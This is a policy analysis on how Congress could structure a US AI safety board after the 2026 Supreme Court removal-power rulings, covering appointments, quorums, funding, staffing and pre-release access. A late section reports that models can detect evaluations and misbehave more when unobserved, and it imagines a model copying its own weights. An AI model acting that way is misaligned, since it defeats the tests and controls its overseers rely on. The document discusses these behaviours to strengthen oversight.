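Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same history differently. In her account, the House debated in 1789 whether the Senate had to approve removals. It decided that the President could act without the Senate, but it did not decide that Congress could never limit his reasons for removing an officer. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment.

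She also argued that 140 years of practice should count for a lot. More than a dozen presidents had worked with Congress to build agencies on this model, and almost none had objected.

Her most practical point for a new board is that other safeguards depend on removal protection. Despite the limit on how many FTC seats each party can hold, the commission had only Republicans after the March 2025 firings, and by the day of the decision it had two members left. A party limit restricts whom the President can appoint, but it doesn't require him to appoint anyone from the other party or keep them in office.

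### What the Court left open

The majority explicitly avoided several questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the long-term impact is hard to predict, although similar protections at dozens of agencies now look precarious. Four groups of officials may still be able to keep theirs:

- **The Federal Reserve's governors**, whose case the Court decided the same day.
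- **Judges of specialised courts outside the regular judiciary**, such as the Tax Court. The government's own lawyer agreed that they raise different questions.
- **Members of bodies that use no executive power.** The opinion contrasts the power to sue with work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress.
- **Inferior officers**, who work under a more senior official. The majority opinion doesn't directly address them.

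It is disputed whether Slaughter applies to the last and largest group, which would include an AI board's engineers. Lawfare argues that the ruling is best read as covering only principal officers, the most senior ones, because the majority didn't cite the separate precedents on everyone else. But Roberts quoted James Madison on a "chain of dependence" reaching down to the lowest officers. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the ABA Journal that the ruling could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

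### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025, President Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". The government said the allegations were sufficient cause and didn't dispute that Congress could impose this requirement.

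In Trump v. Cook, the Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay on as a Federal Reserve governor while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out three main holdings. Courts can review whether the President had cause to remove a governor. The President must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removing her. Congress can constitutionally protect governors from removal without cause.

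The third holding rests on history. In 1791, Congress created the First Bank of the United States to help maintain a sound currency. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. The Second Bank, created in 1816, was similarly independent, since the President could remove only five of its 25 directors. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy, and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition. He added that the later period without such a bank brought "ruinous financial panics" (quoted in NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure*, 2026).

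The exception has narrow support on the Court. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh supported the results in both Slaughter and Cook. The three other justices in the Cook majority had dissented in Slaughter. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions and thought the Court shouldn't have reached the constitutional question.

### Could an AI safety board claim an exception?

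The argument for protecting the Federal Reserve has three premises that an AI board could try to adapt: the founders protected something similar, the work falls outside ordinary executive power, and political interference would do serious harm.

The board's lawyers would need a founding-era analogy, since nobody then regulated anything like a frontier model. The closest is probably the patent board of 1790, which decided whether inventions were useful and important enough to deserve a patent. But its members were the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General, and the President could dismiss all three.

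Steamboat inspection is a closer parallel to AI safety oversight. After a series of boiler explosions, Congress required inspections in 1838 and had federal judges choose the inspectors. But that law came almost fifty years after the First Congress, and having judges choose inspectors isn't the same as protecting the heads of a national regulator from removal.

In Slaughter, the dissent offered three founding-era examples, including a commission that managed the national debt with the Chief Justice as a member. The majority rejected them all because it thought the President could remove the members from that work. Since those examples weren't close enough to protect the FTC's independence, a comparison to steamboat regulation is unlikely to protect an AI board's.

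**A function outside executive power.** The answer here depends on what Congress asks the board to do. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A rough application to an AI board looks like this:

| What the board would do | Is it executive power? | Could Congress protect its members? |
|---|---|---|
| Write binding safety rules | Yes | Almost certainly not |
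| Order a developer to delay a release | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Sue a developer for a civil penalty | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Investigate an incident and report to Congress | Perhaps not | Possibly |
| Judge disputes as a separate court | Undecided | Possibly |
| Give technical advice | Probably not | Probably |

The less power the board has, the better its chances of keeping removal protection. Senator Warner's AI Risk Board might qualify because it would only advise, but a board that could stop a dangerous release would not.

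The fourth row is the most promising for the incident-investigation bodies that Senator Markey and Representatives Luttrell and Torres have proposed. Members of these bodies could argue that they only inform Congress and the public. That argument is far from certain to succeed, because Markey's board could subpoena private companies, which looks more like enforcement, and Sotomayor expects the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, to be among the agencies that lose their independence.

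Congress could strengthen the argument for the investigators' independence by placing them in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. They could then publish a report that embarrassed the White House, but Congress couldn't give them the power to enforce the law.

The board's strongest argument for independence is the harm that political interference could cause. Suppose testers find that a model can break into hospital networks, and the White House delays the finding for six weeks because it would spoil a trade deal. If someone steals or publishes the model's weights during the delay, no later correction can recall them. A president may want a strong economy before an election and leave the risk to a successor, much as presidents are tempted to want low interest rates.

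But harm alone isn't enough to justify independence. Sotomayor made a similar argument about nuclear energy, dangerous products and chemical disasters, and it lost. The Federal Reserve could also point to actual financial panics, while an AI board would mostly be predicting disasters.

An exception for a full regulator therefore looks very unlikely. The argument for one would fail on the second premise even if a judge accepted a generous analogy on the first.

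### Putting the board inside the Federal Reserve

Even if the Federal Reserve's governors have removal protection, Congress couldn't extend it to the AI safety board's members just by making the Federal Reserve the host agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is part of the Federal Reserve System, but the Supreme Court still struck down its director's removal protection in Seila Law.

Congress could instead make the governors the AI board. They already have secure terms and a budget that Congress doesn't vote on. They know how to supervise large companies that are reluctant to disclose bad news, but they have no particular ability to judge whether a model has escaped from its test environment.

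The legal risk is also serious. Jones Day (2026) notes that it is unclear how much executive power the Federal Reserve can use while its governors are protected from removal. The Fed already regulates banks and can seek civil penalties, and neither activity is monetary policy. If the governors also started blocking AI releases, a developer could sue and argue that they had gone far beyond anything the First Bank of the United States did.

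A court might strike down only the AI powers, or it might decide that governors with so much executive power can't have removal protection at all. A doubtful benefit for AI oversight doesn't seem worth risking the independence of interest-rate decisions.

### A separate court for AI disputes

Congress could also use the Tax Court as a model. Its judges hear disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service but are not part of that agency. They serve 15-year terms instead of having the life tenure of regular federal judges, but the President can remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

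A panel of judges with technical training could work alongside an AI safety board in the Commerce Department. The board would test models, write rules and issue orders. If a developer contested an order, the panel would hear the evidence and decide the case. The President could fire the board's members, but perhaps not the judges.

It is uncertain whether the judges could keep this protection. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) describes Roberts and Kavanaugh looking, at oral argument, for a way to limit their theory, partly out of concern for such judges. But the dissent pointed out that the Court has treated decisions by executive agencies as uses of executive power even when they resemble court judgments. The FTC's power to hold in-house trials was one of the three that caused it to lose its protection. An AI court would have the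 best chance of keeping its protection if it were completely separate from the board and only decided cases.

Independent judges would protect against only one kind of political interference. If the President told the board to punish a developer that had criticised him, the judges could throw the case out. But they could do nothing if he told the board to leave a friendly developer alone, because nobody would bring a case. The second kind is the greater threat to the public, because it could leave a dangerous model running.

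### Who may appoint the members

The constitutional rules on appointments would already make it hard to give Warner's AI Risk Board real power, and they make independence even harder. Only inferior officers can take office without Senate confirmation, and officers usually count as inferior if a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises their work.

The Court applied this test to part of the Commerce Department in United States v. Arthrex (2021). The Secretary of Commerce had appointed about 200 patent judges, who could cancel a company's patent, and no superior could review their decisions. The Court held that inferior officers couldn't have this unreviewable power, so it let the Senate-confirmed director of the patent office review their decisions.

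Kennedy v. Braidwood Management (2025) concerned a panel of health experts whose recommendations decide which preventive services most insurers must cover for free. The Secretary of Health and Human Services appoints the members. The Court ruled 6–3 that they were validly appointed inferior officers, but only because the Secretary could remove them at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. The statute said the members should be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure, but that wording gave them very little protection from the Secretary's control.

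An AI board inside Commerce would face the same choice:

| | Secretary appoints the members | President appoints, Senate confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Can their decisions be final within the department? | No, the Secretary must be able to review them | Yes, if Congress bars the Secretary from interfering |
| Who could dismiss them? | The Secretary, and perhaps the President directly | The President, at will |
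| How soon could they start? | Within weeks | Often months, and longer if the Senate objects |

Suppose the Secretary appoints five board members and they order a developer to keep a model off the market. If the statute made the order final, the developer could ask a court to strike it down, arguing that the members had too much power for officials the Senate never confirmed. Letting the Secretary review the order would make it much easier to defend in court, but the Secretary could then cancel it to save an export deal.

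The Secretary alone would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, whereas the President appoints FERC's commissioners with Senate confirmation. A board meant to resist the Commerce Secretary therefore needs Senate-confirmed members, which would delay its start. Congress could shorten the delay by letting a confirmed official from elsewhere in the department run the board for a few months.

The law may still allow some protection from removal for officials below the board's members. In 1886 and 1988, the Court upheld limits on removing certain inferior officers. *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* suggests that Slaughter could even make it easier to protect officials who judge cases, because their superiors now answer to the President. In recent years, though, the Court has described the exception as covering officers with limited duties and no role in making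 policy. The person who runs a test laboratory might fit that description, but someone who decides what risk is acceptable wouldn't.

### White House review

A president can influence a board without firing anyone. Since 1981, presidents have required executive departments to send their most important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that checks the rules' costs and benefits and can return them. Independent agencies were mostly exempt from this review until 18 February 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14215.

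The order extends the review to these agencies. It also has the White House budget director set performance standards for their leaders and lets the director adjust how the agencies spend their money. It bars their staff from taking a legal position that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's.

The last part could matter as much as the review of rules. For example, Congress might require a safety test before a developer "deploys" a model, and the board might think this includes letting the model run unattended on the company's own network. If the Attorney General decided that only public releases count, the board would have to accept that reading, and this risky internal use would not require a test, even though no rule had changed.

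The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. This is another reason to doubt that AI oversight would stay independent there, because checking a developer's safeguards is much more like supervising a bank than like setting interest rates.

Slaughter makes the order much easier to enforce because the President no longer needs a ground to dismiss a commissioner. In 2025, a commissioner who ignored the order could at least argue that doing so wasn't a lawful ground for dismissal.

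A later president could revoke the executive order, and Congress could exempt some of the board's work from review by statute. The review covers rules, not orders to a single company, so the board could order a company to stop a release without waiting for review. But a president who could no longer demand a formal review could still try to influence the board by calling its chair.

### Is presidential control a loss or a gain?

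The majority sees its decision as a gain for voters. If officials use government power badly, people need to know whom to blame, and they can vote against a president but not a commissioner. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* welcomes the ruling for this reason.

This argument has some force for AI. Suppose a protected board whose members' terms ran until 2033 approved a model that later shut down the power grid. A new president elected to fix the problem would have to work with the members who had missed it. Decisions about frontier models also affect defence and foreign policy, where voters already hold the President responsible.

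Protected experts aren't always neutral either. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been loyalty to the Republican Party and close ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. Roberts wrote that an agency shielded from the President may become more obedient to Congress, quoting a 2001 article by Kagan. An AI board whose members had all worked for developers could be independent of the White House and still favor the industry.

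The dissenters think that people need a regulator to make impartial decisions and keep rules that don't change with every election, as well as to be accountable to the President. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) criticises the majority for weakening checks on executive power, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* calls the policy consequences "mixed and potentially troubling".

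The danger for an AI board is that the President has his own interests in the companies it regulates. The government buys their models, wants them to beat Chinese competitors and sometimes fights them in court. A president could use the board to reward a developer that cooperated and punish one that refused a military contract. Even if he never did, a developer that lost a case might reasonably suspect that he had, and other countries might not trust the board's test results.

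Elections are also a crude way to correct presidential interference. Voters choose a president every four years based on many issues, and a second-term president can't run again. Voters also can't punish interference they never hear about, and much of the evidence on frontier models would be secret.

The accountability argument is therefore strongest when the President acts in public. If he overrules the board in a signed letter and the model later causes a disaster, the public will know whose decision it was, but if he privately tells the chair to drop the matter, he can control the outcome and avoid the blame. Congress could require the board to publish its own recommendation and any instruction to change it, with secret technical details removed. A president might challenge that requirement as an intrusion on confidential advice, but the challenge would be hard to reconcile with the claim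 that presidential control is meant to let voters see who is responsible.

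## Members, money and staff

To take over an AI safety board, a president has to replace its members and fire the current ones without much political damage. Most of the protections that Congress can still write into a statute make the members harder to replace or the firings more politically damaging. The board also needs money and staff, because even excellent members can't test anything without computers.

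### What a statute can still protect

Staggered terms used to make a commission's membership change gradually. On a typical five-member commission, one seat opened each year, so a new president usually had to wait for a majority. Since Slaughter, a five-year term limits how long a member can stay but doesn't guarantee five years of service.

The President can remove a board member alone but needs the Senate to confirm a replacement. The U.S. Supreme Court left that Senate power untouched. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) explains that the law letting presidents install acting officials mostly doesn't cover commissions. A president who fired all five members would therefore have no board until the Senate confirmed new ones. This makes it harder to install an obedient board, but it doesn't stop a president from leaving the board empty.

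A statute can also require expertise, for example that two members have spent at least five years building or testing machine-learning systems. This would keep unqualified donors out of those seats, but not engineers chosen for their loyalty. Joseph Kelliher, a former FERC chairman, is pessimistic about such rules in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter*. He notes that the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have no qualification requirements, yet presidents have usually appointed respected people to both. He expects fewer such people to want a job they could lose over one vote. He also thinks courts might strike down qualification rules as limits on the President's power to appoint.

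Congress can also still limit how many members come from one party. *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to fire officials, and Cooley's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Authority Over Independent Federal Agencies* points out that whom he may appoint is a separate question. Some lawyers still think party limits are vulnerable, and the National Law Review lists this among the questions the Court left unanswered. An AI board's party limit would probably be valid at first, but a court might strike it down later.

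The bigger weakness of a party-balance rule is practical, as the all-Republican FTC showed. The President can leave the remaining seats empty, give them to independents, or nominate what Kelliher calls "midnight converts", lifelong party members who change their affiliation just before nomination. Asked in March 2025 whether Trump would appoint Democrats to these commissions, the White House press secretary answered "No", according to the Washington Times (2025). The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 16 Democrats Trump fired from 11 party-balanced bodies that lacked removal protection. Nearly 40 percent of such bodies had no Democrats left.

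Party limits did have an effect when presidents cooperated. A 2018 study by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, which Bednar and Phillips cite, found that the limits meaningfully shaped commissions' ideological make-up. They could matter again from January 2027, because a Democratic Senate could refuse to confirm the President's nominees unless he paired them with Democrats. He could still fire the Democrats afterwards, though the Senate might then stop confirming anyone.

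Congress could also require the President to give it written reasons for dismissing a member. A similar law already requires 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for dismissing inspectors general, who audit departments from the inside. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but didn't reinstate them, partly because he could then give notice and fire them again.

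For an AI board, even the 30-day wait might be unconstitutional after Slaughter, because the President couldn't remove the member during it. A duty to publish reasons on the day of the dismissal would be easier to defend. It wouldn't prevent the dismissal, but it would let people judge the President's explanation, for example if a member was dismissed for incompetence just after she voted to delay a favoured company's model.

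Published votes and dissents offer similar protection. If the board votes 3–2 to allow a release and the two dissenters describe the test results that worried them, Congress and the developer's customers would learn about a risk that the majority might have preferred not to disclose. This protection disappears once the President has fired everyone who might dissent, so the statute should also require the staff's test summaries to be published on a fixed schedule, with dangerous details removed.

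Direct reporting protects a board most against interference by its host department. The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have CAISI's director report every year to two congressional committees on the office's budget, its staff shortages and the security-relevant capabilities that models have or may soon have. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The draft doesn't forbid the Commerce Secretary to edit the annual report before Congress receives it, but Congress could add that ban. The ban would restrain a Secretary more reliably than a president, because the Justice Department has argued since the 1980s that Congress can't bar the President from reviewing his subordinates' reports.

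### When too few members are left

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part before a board can act. Congress most often sets it at a majority of all seats, so that two members of a five-member commission can't make policy while the other three are away. In 2025 this rule helped leave some commissions unable to act after members were dismissed. Bednar and Phillips list 15 commissions that lacked a quorum for at least a month between 20 January and 7 October 2025. Dismissals were the immediate cause at eight of them, and most of the others lost members to resignations or expired terms.

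The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs. It has three seats and needs two members to decide cases. In early 2025, while the government was dismissing thousands of employees, one member retired and the President removed another, so the board could no longer decide those employees' appeals. The board had the same problem from 2017 to 2022 because the Senate was slow to confirm members, which left a backlog of 3,800 cases, according to another post on Notice & Comment.

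A board without a quorum can't decide appeals, which can help the party that lost the initial ruling. A judge at the National Labor Relations Board found that Amazon had broken the law during a union vote at its facility in Bessemer, Alabama, and ordered a new vote. Amazon challenged the finding, which sent the case to the full board, but the board had no quorum (ABC 17 News). If an AI board lacked a quorum, a developer that lost before its hearing officer would have the same incentive to appeal and wait.

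Some commissions kept operating after losing members because they had different quorum rules. The President removed three of the five members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025, but an unusual clause in its statute makes two members a quorum for six months when only two remain. Other commissions require only a majority of the members in office, so one remaining member is a quorum. Kelliher notes that a single person has run the five-seat Commodity Futures Trading Commission for more than a year.

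A president could use either kind of quorum to weaken an AI board. With a fixed quorum of three, he could shut it down by firing three members. With a quorum that shrinks, he could fire four and leave all the board's power with the one he liked. Voting rules can have the same effect. The Election Assistance Commission has no quorum rule, but it needs three votes to act. *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (Turley, 2026) reports that Trump removed its members in July 2026, less than two weeks after the Slaughter ruling, partly for failing to put voter identification in place.

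Lawyers disagree about whether a president may disable a commission by dismissing members it needs for a quorum. Bednar and Phillips argue that the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed forbids this, and that courts could block such a dismissal until the Senate confirms a replacement. Kelliher thinks a president could cite the same duty to challenge the quorum rule itself, since a fixed quorum stops the commission from executing the law. After Slaughter, Kelliher's argument looks at least as likely to succeed, so Congress shouldn't count on a court to keep the board running.

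Congress could instead set different minimums for different jobs:

- **Rules:** three members to issue or repeal one. Bednar and Phillips firmly oppose letting a commission make rules without a quorum, and one remaining member shouldn't be able to erase five years of work.
- **Orders to one company:** two members, for up to a year. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a similar clause for its chair and one other member.
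- **Emergencies with fewer than two members:** a temporary panel of Senate-confirmed officials from other agencies. The Export-Import Bank's statute provides for a temporary board made up mostly of people who hold other government posts.
- **Routine work:** testing and the collection of incident reports go to the staff in the statute itself. Courts have generally let staff keep using delegated powers after a quorum disappears. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission delegated some of its powers in December 2024 for this reason, KVIA reports.

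The statute could also let a member whose term has ended stay on if leaving would deprive the board of a quorum. This helps when the Senate is slow to confirm a successor, but it does not protect the quorum if members are dismissed.

The AI safety board should not adopt Bednar and Phillips's proposal that a commission have no quorum unless its members come from at least two parties. That rule would let the President halt oversight by firing the only member from the other party.

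Senator Warner's S.5061 lets the board write its own quorum rule at its first meeting. That is tolerable for an advisory panel, but if the board could issue orders, a developer would probably challenge the rule the first time it lost a case. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by putting one under secretary in charge, whom an acting official can quickly replace. The disadvantage is that the President can take over the whole office by dismissing one person.

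### Where the money comes from

A board's budget can come from taxpayers or from the companies it regulates, and Congress can keep or give up yearly control of it.

| Method | Existing example | Who decides the yearly amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Most agencies | Congress | Sudden cuts and shutdowns |
| Fees, but Congress controls spending | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress | Little extra independence |
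| Fees that the agency keeps | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | The agency | Dependence on the largest payers |
| Standing transfer | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Its director, up to a limit | A hostile director can ask for nothing |

Annual appropriations keep the board answerable to elected politicians but make planning hard. A chair who angered an appropriations committee could lose a third of the testers the following year. Work can also stop when Congress fails to agree on spending, and the shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. In that time a developer could finish training a model and release it.

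The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges companies roughly $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application and more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. These fees cover nearly all of its budget, which spares taxpayers most of the cost. But Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so the fees do not make it much more independent.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is a closer model for a board inside a department. It is part of the Treasury, but it is funded by half-yearly charges that rise with each bank's assets, and it doesn't need Congress to release the money. A standing transfer, like the consumer bureau's, goes further because the money doesn't come from the companies. The Supreme Court upheld the bureau's funding in 2024, but the bureau's acting directors have since shown that such funding does little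 to protect an agency from its own leadership.

The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives mixes two of these methods. It authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, which Congress would still have to appropriate. It also lets the director charge large developers and licensed auditors for the office's costs and spend the money without another vote. The combination is good because appropriations could pay for the first year while the director works out the fees. But the section that creates the office and its fees would expire three years after the bill became law, so the director would have to write a fee rule, hire people and collect the money while everyone knew that the office and its fees might soon end.

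### Splitting $100 million among five developers

Suppose fees had to cover the whole $100 million. One simple formula would divide a quarter of it equally and the rest in proportion to each company's yearly spending on AI. If the five together spent $100 billion, each would pay:

*fee = $5 million + $75 million × (its AI spending ÷ $100 billion)*

The spending figures below are invented.

| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Fee | Fee as a share of spending |
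|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $35 million | 0.0875% |
| B | $25 billion | $23.75 million | 0.095% |
| C | $20 billion | $20 million | 0.1% |
| D | $10 billion | $12.5 million | 0.125% |
| E | $5 billion | $8.75 million | 0.175% |

None of the companies would have trouble paying. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on servers and data centres. At that rate it spends $100 million in less than ten hours. The FRONTIER Act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If a company at the bottom of that tier paid a fifth of the $100 million budget, its share would be 0.6 percent of its yearly AI spending.

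The flat part makes E pay twice A's rate, which seems acceptable because testing a small company's dangerous model takes about as much work as testing a large one's. The board's reliance on A for 35 percent of its funding is a more serious problem. If A stopped training frontier models, or persuaded a court to suspend the fee rule, the board would have to lay people off. The June draft makes this worse by limiting fees to the office's costs, which leaves little room for a reserve. Congress could allow a reserve worth six months of spending and make the remaining developers cover any gap.

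Relying on one company for revenue has a bad precedent. The Office of Thrift Supervision, another bank supervisor inside the Treasury, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from Washington Mutual. Its examiners found serious problems in the bank's lending for years, but their superiors did little about them, and in 2008 the bank became the largest in American history to fail. Washington Mutual could also have switched to another supervisor, taking its fees with it. An AI developer would have no other federal board to switch to, which removes the worst incentive, to be lenient so that a company doesn't leave. But A's share would still be more than twice Washington Mutual's.

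Fees can also come with conditions. Drug companies began paying the FDA for reviews in 1992, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. It renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years. If developers offered an AI board generous funding in exchange for 20-day reviews, the deadline could weaken the tests more than a smaller budget would.

### Whether funding and independence change behaviour

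The best evidence on fee-funded regulators comes from banking. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela found that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid more in fees. They separated the effect of fees from the effect of bank size by using the points in federal fee schedules where the rate changes with size.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) compared how federal and state supervisors applied the same rules to banks that they took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Where state supervisors were more lenient, more banks failed. The paper attributed the gap partly to the states' concern for their local economies and partly to their resources.

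This fits the worry that Commerce's interest in AI exports would soften its reading of test results, even if everybody involved is honest.

There is less evidence on the effects of formal independence. In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent central bank and elect politicians who keep prices stable, so legal independence may not have caused the lower inflation. An AI board would also have no outcome as easy to measure as inflation.

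### Independence from the industry

Many of the board's best recruits would come from developers, and many would go back. Their experience could help the board, because people who have trained frontier models know where the problems tend to be. But testers who expect to return could be reluctant to upset a future employer.

Studies of this revolving door disagree. deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 accounting cases. Overall, lawyers who later moved to private firms seem to have been more aggressive in court, perhaps because winning showed off their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among patent examiners at the Commerce Department, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A model tester's job is more like the examiner's, because both can do a company a favour in technical decisions that hardly anyone reads,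 while a trial lawyer's work is public.

Criminal law already bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The ban would cover a tester who kept $2 million of a former employer's shares. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell, so the board might have to keep some recruits away from their old employer's models for a long time. Officials who leave face limits on lobbying their old agency, but most can immediately take a job with a company they regulated.

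Congress barred senior bank examiners from accepting pay from a bank for a year after leaving their job if they recently had lead responsibility for examining it. The same rule would suit an AI board's lead testers. A year is a long time in AI, though, and some good people would refuse the job. The board could offset this by paying testers for part of the waiting period, a small expense compared with the harm from a bad test.

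Salaries are the harder problem. The June draft would lift the 15-person limit on one of NIST's special hiring powers and let the Commerce Secretary pay CAISI's technical staff up to the Vice President's salary, about $290,000 a year. That is excellent pay for the government, but senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times as much, mostly in shares. Money isn't decisive for everyone, though. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for less than the proposed American ceiling. They also wanted to work on AI safety, with good access to models and alongside colleagues they respected.

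At an average of $300,000 each, including benefits, 150 employees would cost $45 million of the $100 million budget, leaving $55 million for computing and secure rooms. Under the draft, the Secretary would appoint these employees, not CAISI's director. A Secretary who disliked the office's findings could therefore leave its jobs unfilled without touching its budget. Letting the director do the hiring, as FERC's chair does, would be safer.

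Warner's AI Risk Board would give voting seats to some current employees of developers. An AI board with real powers could instead treat current employees differently from former ones and hear their advice without letting them vote, as the FDA does with industry representatives on its drug advisory committees.

Conflict-of-interest rules can also leave the board without a quorum. Suppose a five-member board has one empty seat and two members who used to work for the same developer. When that developer's model comes up, both stand aside, leaving two members when the quorum is three. The company with the most former employees on the board would then be the hardest to regulate. One sentence in the statute could prevent this by counting members who stand aside towards the quorum but not letting them vote.

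## Getting information from developers

CAISI currently gets its access by agreement, so its testers can examine only what a developer lets them see, and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse or withdraw. A statute could give the board early access to models, inspectors inside the companies, and the power to demand documents and require incident reports. It could also protect employees who talk to the board. A board with only one of these powers would be fairly easy to mislead.

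### Access before release

The proposals differ on who sees a model and when.

| Proposal | Who gets access | When | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Government evaluators | Up to 30 days before "trusted partners" | No |
| Warner's S.5061 | The NSA's AI Security Center | At least 21 days before release | Yes |
| Warner's September bill | The AI Safety Board | 45 days before release | Yes |
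| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Before internal and external deployment | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A private verification organisation, for very large developers | All year, with a report at least every six months | Yes |

The U.S. Senate bill S.5061 would require a developer to provide a model's weights, configuration files and any software needed to run it. With the weights, testers can retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, which they can't do with an ordinary customer account.

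The bill gives much less detail about what happens during the 21 days. King & Spalding notes that it doesn't cover what happens if the NSA runs out of time, how to settle a disagreement about the results, or how the company would take part in a classified review. The Institute for Security and Technology raised a similar problem with another plan, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. It concluded that such a rule would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry out the reviews.

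Extending the testing window from 21 days to 45 would not increase the total amount of work the board's testers can do. Suppose the board has 60 testers, and five developers each release a model every six weeks. With either window, the testers can do 360 weeks of work in each six-week period, or 72 weeks per model. The extra days would help with slow experiments and with weeks when three developers release at once, but the board would need more testers or better tools to test each model more thoroughly.

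The developer might also keep training the model during the window. S.5061 doesn't require the released model to be the one the NSA tested. Congress could easily fix this by requiring the developer to record a digital fingerprint of the weights it hands over and tell the board about any later change. The board could then decide whether a change was large enough to need new tests.

### Models that recognise a test

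A deeper problem with pre-release tests is that a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more in some tests when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

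Pollution regulators had the same problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars' software detected when they were being tested in a laboratory and turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending it.

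A board therefore needs more than a copy of the finished model. Logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company would be especially useful, because the model is less likely to treat that work as a test. Testers would also want the weights, to look for internal signs that the model had detected the test, and some earlier versions from training, to see when a behaviour appeared. S.5061 would provide the weights but not the logs or the earlier versions.

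### Inspectors inside the company

The NRC has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them an office and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves inspectors to a different plant within seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the people they inspect. The largest national banks have also had teams of federal examiners on their premises all year.

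*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, based on both of these programmes. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing officials in weapons factories to watch the work as it happens. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers by law.

The main advantage of evaluators with internal access to a developer is that they could see models no customer has used. If such a model found a stray password overnight and began copying its own weights, a tester waiting for a pre-release copy might never hear about it. An evaluator who can read the security team's messages would probably know by the next morning and could ask for the logs before anyone deleted them.

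The cost is modest because there are few developers. Ten evaluators at each of five companies would cost about $15 million a year at $300,000 each, out of the $100 million that the June House draft would authorise for CAISI.

Inspectors on site can miss a lot. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should have caught the problem, and that its inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades in 2012 while dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its reports to the examiners.

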